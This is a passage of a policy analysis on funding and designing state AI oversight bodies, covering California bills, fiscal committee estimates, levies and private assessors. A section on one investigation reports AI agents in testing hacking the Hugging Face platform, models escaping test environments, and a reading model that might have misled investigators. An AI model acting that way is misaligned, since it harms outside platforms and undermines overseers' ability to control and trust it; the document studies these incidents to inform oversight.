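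Most of the organized opposition had ended by the final vote. In early August, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and a Los Angeles-area business group opposed the bill or demanded changes. The Senate's August 30 analysis lists only the Business Software Alliance as an opponent.

Removing the commission probably saved money, but legislators never learned how much. The Assembly's analyses of the rewritten bill list its fiscal effect as "Unknown". The Senate's analysis for the final vote included two estimates, one for the 2025 version of the bill and one for the commission that McNerney had just removed. No senator voted against the bill, even though a senator who relied on the Senate's analysis would have believed that the bill could cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

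### Opposition that doesn't need a fiscal committee

Fiscal committees stopped only one of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's three bills on automated decisions. The Assembly's fiscal committee held AB 331 on its suspense file in 2023. A similar bill, AB 2930, passed the fiscal committees in 2024 but died on the Senate floor without a vote. AB 1018 also passed the fiscal committees, then stalled on the Senate floor in 2025 and again in 2026.

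The governor can also veto a bill that both fiscal committees have approved. Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, after both houses passed it in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). McNerney tried again with SB 947, which became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

Newsom has sometimes given cost as a reason for a veto. In 2024 he vetoed SB 892, which would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the Department of Technology set standards for them. He warned of "implementation delays and higher expenses for critical projects". These were the costs of disrupting the state's own computer projects, which could have been much larger than the salaries of the people writing the standards.

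Business opposition did not predict the August 13 votes well. CalChamber's *Affordability Agenda Recap Following Key Fiscal Hurdle* (2026) counts 31 bills the Chamber had labeled "Cost Drivers" for businesses and consumers. Only six were still active and on the suspense file, and the committees held one of them, a lower rate than for bills in general. The Chamber lost on both SB 947 and SB 951, the bill on notice of job losses.

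The Chamber's opposition may have mattered more before August. Twenty-five of the 31 bills it targeted never reached the hearing. Lawmakers also removed the right to bring private lawsuits from an antitrust bill before the committee voted on it. The Chamber credits its record to months of advocacy, though some of those bills would have failed anyway.

Opposition best explains the loss of the Frontier Model Division and SB 813's commission, because both bills made other concessions to business at the same time. The government's lack of interest explains the failure of Britain's AI Authority. Cost is a more convincing explanation for CalCompute, which was never funded, and for the hold on AB 1405 in 2025. Quiet decisions by leaders may explain what happened to SB 1106 and SCR 82.

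These judgments are tentative because there are only a few cases, most come from one state, and they leave out any body that a sponsor gave up on before publishing a bill.

### How far to trust an estimate

Comparing an estimate with what the state later paid is a limited test of the estimate's accuracy. For SB 53, California's Department of Justice predicted $2 million a year and later asked for $2.1 million, but the same department made both calculations. An agency that pads its estimate can pad its budget request too, and it will probably spend what it gets. Agencies also seldom track the cost of one law separately from the rest of their work.

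Larger errors came from late changes to a bill, as when an amendment to SB 53 moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, or from doubts about what a bill covered, as with Colorado's AI Act.

The Office of Emergency Services produced a much larger figure for SB 833 than it did for SB 53:

| Bill | What the office would do | Positions | Yearly cost after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
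| SB 833 | Oversee its own AI systems | 6 | $2.6 million |
| SB 53 | Collect incident reports from AI developers | 2 | $618,000 |

SB 833 called for real-time monitoring, which may explain why the office wanted three times as many people to watch its own software as to receive reports from the whole frontier AI industry. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. The estimate also included training and software. Legislators can't tell whether the estimate is inflated without seeing the assumptions behind it.

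The state fire agency said it already used human oversight for its AI tools but couldn't say what this cost, so the committee's staff gave a range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. The agency can hardly predict the cost of stricter oversight without knowing what its current oversight costs.

Testing whether agencies skew their cost estimates would require data on many bills. A researcher could compare an agency's estimates for bills the governor supports with its estimates for similar bills the governor opposes, then check those estimates against what the enacted bills cost.

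Another comparison could test whether the suspense file itself reduces a bill's chances. The Assembly committee's threshold is $150,000, so a bill estimated to cost $160,000 normally goes on the file, while one estimated at $140,000 doesn't, despite the small difference in cost. If bills just above the threshold fail much more often than those just below it, the procedure accounts for some of those failures. Agencies could bias this test by adjusting their estimates to fall on the other side of the threshold.

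AB 1405 is the closest thing to an experiment among the AI bills, because the Senate committee held it in 2025 and passed it a year later, apparently with the same estimate. One bill can't show how much estimates matter in general, but a cost of $5–10 million a year was clearly not enough by itself to stop this one.

### The case for fiscal review

Fiscal committees have a good argument for stopping a body that nobody plans to fund. A regulator without staff can't read reports or investigate, but the public may believe that someone is watching because the regulator exists. SB 53 left California's Department of Justice without money for six months to carry out its new duties. SB 833 would have required agencies to appoint people to oversee AI systems, and those people might not have been properly trained if the Department of Technology hadn't received its three positions.

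SB 813 as enacted carries a similar risk, since it gives GovOps neither money nor fees for choosing assessors. If GovOps can't afford people who understand the subject, it may designate weak assessors. That could be worse than designating none, because a developer can use an assessor's audit as evidence in court.

Small costs also add up. The committees released 626 bills on August 13. If each cost only the minimum that normally sends a bill to the suspense file ($50,000 a year in the Senate and $150,000 in the Assembly), together they would cost about $53 million a year. Someone has to choose among the bills, and a policy committee is poorly suited to do so because it considers only one subject at a time.

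Reviewing costs can also improve a bill. The fiscal committee's analysis of SB 813 includes the Department of Technology's warning about overlap with SB 53, so legislators could weigh it before voting. Whatever the department's motives, two state bodies giving conflicting advice on the same models would have been a problem.

A fiscal committee doesn't fund a bill by passing it, as the Department of Justice found with SB 53. Fiscal review keeps an office from opening without funding only if legislators hold the bill, cut its duties to fit the money available, or make the office wait for an appropriation. On August 13 the Assembly committee made a redistricting commission in San Bernardino wait for an appropriation.

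Holding a bill without explanation is the least useful of these choices. If the Senate committee had told Bauer-Kahan in 2025 that $5 million a year was too much for a register of auditors, she could have asked GovOps for a plainer website or proposed a higher fee. If the committee instead objected because it thought California didn't need AI auditors yet, a cheaper register wouldn't have helped.

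## Designing an oversight body that is cheap to run

A sponsor who learns that an oversight body would cost too much can often redesign it. The bills in California, Colorado and New York suggest eight ways to lower the estimate, each with a drawback.

| Design choice | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Use an existing agency | Managers, offices, computer systems | Priority, since AI competes with the agency's other work |
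| Cover few firms | Reviews and reports | Oversight of small firms with risky models |
| Have firms file standard documents | Time spent reading and comparing | Detail, and proof that the documents are true |
| Rely on private assessors | Technical staff | Firsthand knowledge of the models |
| Charge a levy | Most of the cost to taxpayers | A reason for legislators to watch the total |
| Phase in duties | Spending in the first years | Protection in those years |
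| Exempt public bodies | Compliance costs across government | Rights for people whom government systems judge |
| Make parts operative only upon appropriation | A firm commitment to spend | Certainty that those parts will ever start |

A levy moves the regulator's costs to developers, while a later start date or a wait for an appropriation postpones them. None of these reduces the regulator's work. Phasing in duties is most useful when an agency learns from the early ones. For example, an office that collects incident reports in its first year can count them before it asks for staff to investigate them.

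Making a program wait for an appropriation suits an optional project such as CalCompute better than a core duty. If SB 53 had also made incident reporting wait for an appropriation, legislators could have blocked the reporting simply by not funding it.

Exempting public bodies saves a lot of money in a law on automated decisions, as the AB 1018 estimate showed, but almost none in a law on frontier developers, because state agencies don't train frontier models.

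### Choosing the agency, the firms and the paperwork

The choice of agency affects both what oversight costs and how strictly the state will use its powers. The law firm Jones Walker tells developers to expect New York's Department of Financial Services to supervise them much as it supervises banks' cybersecurity, with detailed document requests and enforcement proceedings. California assigned incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services (OES), which has more experience responding to disasters than examining companies.

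Moving a duty to another agency doesn't always move its funding. After the September 2025 rewrite of SB 53, a California Legislature floor analysis roughly estimated that OES might need low millions of dollars a year, and the Department of Justice (DOJ) as little as the low hundreds of thousands. The August estimate had left OES out, so legislators had only this rough range for its costs when they voted on the final bill. But the Governor's budget then proposed giving DOJ more than three times as much as OES.

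Covering few firms also has support on policy grounds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for aiming frontier AI laws at large developers rather than at particular models or uses. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes federal rules for developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A spending test can cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which would not face SB 53's stricter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

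California business groups objected that SB 53's revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's expert panel had raised the same concern. The objection is sound, but a regulator that had to find and review many small firms would cost more. As a compromise, SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to submit incident reports and a simpler transparency report.

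Standard documents save time because an analyst can compare ten companies' answers to the same question, but companies can easily fill them with reassuring language. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York's law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from their public transparency reports if they justify the redactions and keep records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An office could limit the problem at low cost by picking two developers at random each year and comparing their documents with their internal records, if it had legal access to them.

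### Pricing a small state office

Suppose a state sets up a stand-alone office to receive incident reports and review the safety frameworks of ten large developers. A safety framework is a developer's document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Each position costs $250,000, as in DOJ's SB 53 estimate. The workloads below are assumptions, and each employee works 1,800 hours a year.

| Job | Yearly work | Positions | Cost |
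|---|---|---|---|
| Review frameworks and reports on new models | 10 developers at 540 hours each | 3 | $750,000 |
| Assess incident reports | 120 reports at 30 hours each | 2 | $500,000 |
| Legal work | Rules, confidentiality, referrals to the Attorney General | 1 | $250,000 |
| Computer systems | Secure filing and storage | 1 | $250,000 |
| Management | Hiring, budget, annual report | 1 | $250,000 |
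| Total | | 8 | $2 million |

If the ten developers share the cost equally, each pays $200,000 a year.

The cost per position may be a little low. In the March 2026 agenda of the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, OES's two SB 53 positions average $309,000, and DOJ's two positions for a law on social media warning labels average about $290,000. At $300,000 a position, the office would cost $2.4 million.

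The first redesign moves the office into an existing department, whose managers and computer staff take over two of the jobs. Developers file their frameworks on a standard form, which halves review time. They also report only incidents that cause actual harm, which cuts the number of reports from 120 to 30. The office now needs three positions and costs $750,000.

The second redesign keeps those changes and requires each developer to hire a private auditor to check its framework. The office no longer reviews frameworks itself. It spends 90 hours on each audit report, and all the reports together take half a staff position. The table uses an assumed cost of $500,000 per audit.

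| | Stand-alone office | Inside an existing department | With private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework or audit review | 3 positions | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Incident reports | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computer systems and management | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost estimate | $2 million | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| Levy per developer | $200,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Auditor's fee per developer | None | None | $500,000 |
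| Total per developer | $200,000 | $75,000 | $550,000 |

The version with auditors has the lowest estimate and costs developers the most. A fiscal committee would see a saving of $1.5 million compared with the stand-alone office, but developers and the state together would spend $5.5 million instead of $2 million. The extra spending could still be worthwhile if the auditors did much more thorough work than three state employees could. The remaining office would have only one lawyer and one analyst, so a single resignation would halve its staff.

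Covering fewer firms lowers the estimate but can raise the levy on each one. If the stand-alone office supervised five developers, it would need half as many people for reviews and incident reports, but still one lawyer, one computer specialist and one manager. Its 5.5 positions would cost $1.375 million, which is 31 percent less, but each developer's share would rise from $200,000 to $275,000.

None of these versions would avoid California's suspense file, even with a levy.

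### What one real investigation cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, along with about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

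Three people couldn't read all that, so they gave most of the reading to AI models. OpenAI gave them the roughly $400,000 in API credits this used, which pay for access to a company's models. Three state employees each earning $250,000 a year would cost about $20,000 for six days. METR's team also did some work elsewhere, but the computing probably cost far more than the labor.

The same $400,000 would be a fifth of the budget for the stand-alone office, more than half for the office inside an existing department, and 80 percent for the version with auditors. It is almost two-thirds of what California planned to give OES for SB 53 in a year. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their price, but a state agency would normally have to pay that price.

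#### Independence

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it depended on the company in other ways. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could redact nonpublic information from the report. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also acknowledged worrying that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers again. That worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its findings.

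Paying for the computing would have solved only part of this problem. A regulator with a legal right to the transcripts wouldn't need an invitation, so it would have less reason to protect the relationship. An office with $400,000 but no right to demand records could be less effective than METR was.

OpenAI also supplied the model that did the reading. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack. A state office could use another company's model, but that would send one developer's confidential records to a competitor. The office could avoid this by running an openly available model on the state's own computers, though the quality would probably be lower.

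#### Staff and computing

METR described its AI readers as "often-unreliable", and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, called the result a "slop-vestigation". Somebody has to test such a system on sample transcripts, notice its mistakes and decide which findings to trust. A lawyer and an analyst who mostly process forms would struggle to do this. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators could hold down costs by automating evaluations, if the automation were good enough. METR's experience suggests that automation replaces many hours of reading but adds a large computing bill and still needs experts.

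The savings from the first redesign could pay for some of this. Adding two technical investigators ($500,000) and computing for one investigation of this size ($400,000) would raise that office's cost to $1.65 million, or $165,000 per developer. That is still less than the cost of the stand-alone office, which had no computing budget.

One investigation a year may not be enough. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Twelve investigations at METR's price would cost $4.8 million in computing alone. Most incidents are probably smaller, so an office would need rules for deciding which ones to investigate fully.

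### Proposals for funding AI oversight

Most published proposals would make the industry pay. ControlAI, an advocacy group, suggests that a federal AI regulator charge fees to the companies it supervises, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on the sector could fund audits and enforcement in a way that depends less on yearly political priorities. One of its models is the FDA's regulation of tobacco, which is funded partly by fees from tobacco companies. As with a levy, the regulator would still need permission to spend the money.

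Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms. According to Claims Journal (2026), companies would pay for its experts and computing, a board of independent specialists would review models, and the federal government would oversee it. Such a body could pay higher salaries than a government office and might not need an appropriation. But it would also carry a greater risk of industry influence, because frontier AI has far fewer companies than the brokerage business and a few of them would supply most of the money.

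The proposals differ on whether a company should choose its own assessor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies should pay for the assessment but neither choose the evaluator nor influence the result. They would pay in advance into a fund with a reserve, with fees scaled so that smaller firms pay less. An independently governed administrator would run the fund, and a public body would approve its budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the auditors' regulator.

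ARI would let developers choose some of the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that examine them. The government would do all the examinations at first, because ARI thinks "no healthy IVO market exists today". Once enough good IVOs existed, a developer would choose one for each kind of risk, and the government would still do its own examination. In the last phase, the government would assign a second IVO to replace most of its own examinations. The regulator would run a fund that passes developers' fees to the IVOs, and an unusual difference between two assessments would prompt a review.

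Comparing two assessments is a good check on leniency, but it means paying for both. Having the regulator assign every assessor is simpler and prevents developers from choosing a lenient one, but the regulator must then know which assessor has the right skills for each model.

ARI would also limit the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from one developer. The limit would protect the IVO's independence but would be hard to apply in a small market. With a limit of 20 percent, an IVO that worked only for frontier developers would need at least five clients. If ten developers each hired one IVO and paid similar fees, they could support only two IVOs. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, so the limit could start above 20 percent.

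Anthropic has suggested that the government fund evaluators or arrange a shared pool of money, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The proposal would also help new organizations become evaluators. That addresses a gap in a system funded only by fees, because a new evaluator has to hire experts and buy computing power before it has any clients.

### When a body exists mainly on paper

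A sponsor can lower an estimate so far that the body can't do its job. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made this objection to a plan to require federal testing of AI models before release. The testing center couldn't block a release, and developers could release their models if it missed its deadline. If the center had too few people and tools to keep up, the requirement would therefore cause no delay and provide little protection.

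An oversight body can need far more staff than early forecasts suggest. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a German draft law that proposed 100 full-time positions for the national body, four times the European Commission's highest 2021 forecast for any member state. Part of the difference comes from extra work, because the German body would also run a supervised testing program for AI systems and a help desk for companies.

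California could soon face a similar gap. The recommendations Newsom announced in November 2026 would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. An official deciding whether to shut down a model used by millions of people would need technical advice within hours, but the two OES positions in the 2026–27 plan were for collecting reports.

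The objection has less force against a body that mainly gathers information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that laws like SB 53 are useful partly because they produce evidence for later policy. Two people who keep a reliable record of incidents can help legislators decide what to regulate. The report also warns that governments must be able to check what companies tell them, and that California needs more capacity for independent assessment.

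*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest score for resources to policies that guarantee "substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding" and include plans for recruiting and training experts. That is a reasonable test of whether a regulator will last, but a bill that met it would often get a higher cost estimate. A sponsor who can't get that money should limit the body's duties to those a smaller staff can carry out.

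### Drafting the bill

Narrow definitions lower an estimate most safely when they determine which companies or systems the law covers. AB 1018 eventually excluded spreadsheets by name, which removed a cost that nobody had intended. A narrow definition of an incident is riskier. SB 53 makes some types of incident reportable only if they result in harm. In August 2026 an OES official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators. In the worked example, limiting reports to actual harm saved 1.5 positions, or $37,500 a year for each developer, which is a small saving if it means missing an event like this one.

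The sponsor should name the agency and consult it before the first fiscal hearing. It helps to ask the agency to state in writing how many reports it expects, how long it thinks each will take, and what kind of employee will read them. GovOps's estimate for the register of auditors lacked those details, and without them legislators can't tell which duty to cut. An agency can still exaggerate, but a committee can more easily challenge an estimate of 30 hours per report than a total of $5 million.

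A bill can also state how many positions the work needs. If SB 813 had called for ten positions for its commission, fiscal staff would have had to explain why they expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The number should be a minimum, with a review after two years, because nobody knows how many incidents developers will report. Stating a number doesn't guarantee the money, but it makes a shortfall obvious when the agency's budget comes up.

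The funding clause should name the source of the money and settle the details that New York's RAISE Act left open. For the $1.65 million office, it could divide the levy among developers in proportion to their revenue from AI and set a yearly maximum that rises with wages. Developers would make their first payment before the duties begin, and the state would lend the office its start-up money until then. Any unspent computing money would stay in a reserve for the next large investigation. The sponsor should request an appropriation in the same year's budget so the office can spend the levy.

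Finally, fiscal staff should update a bill's cost estimate whenever amendments move a duty or create a body. In January 2026, California senators voted on SB 813 with an outdated estimate.
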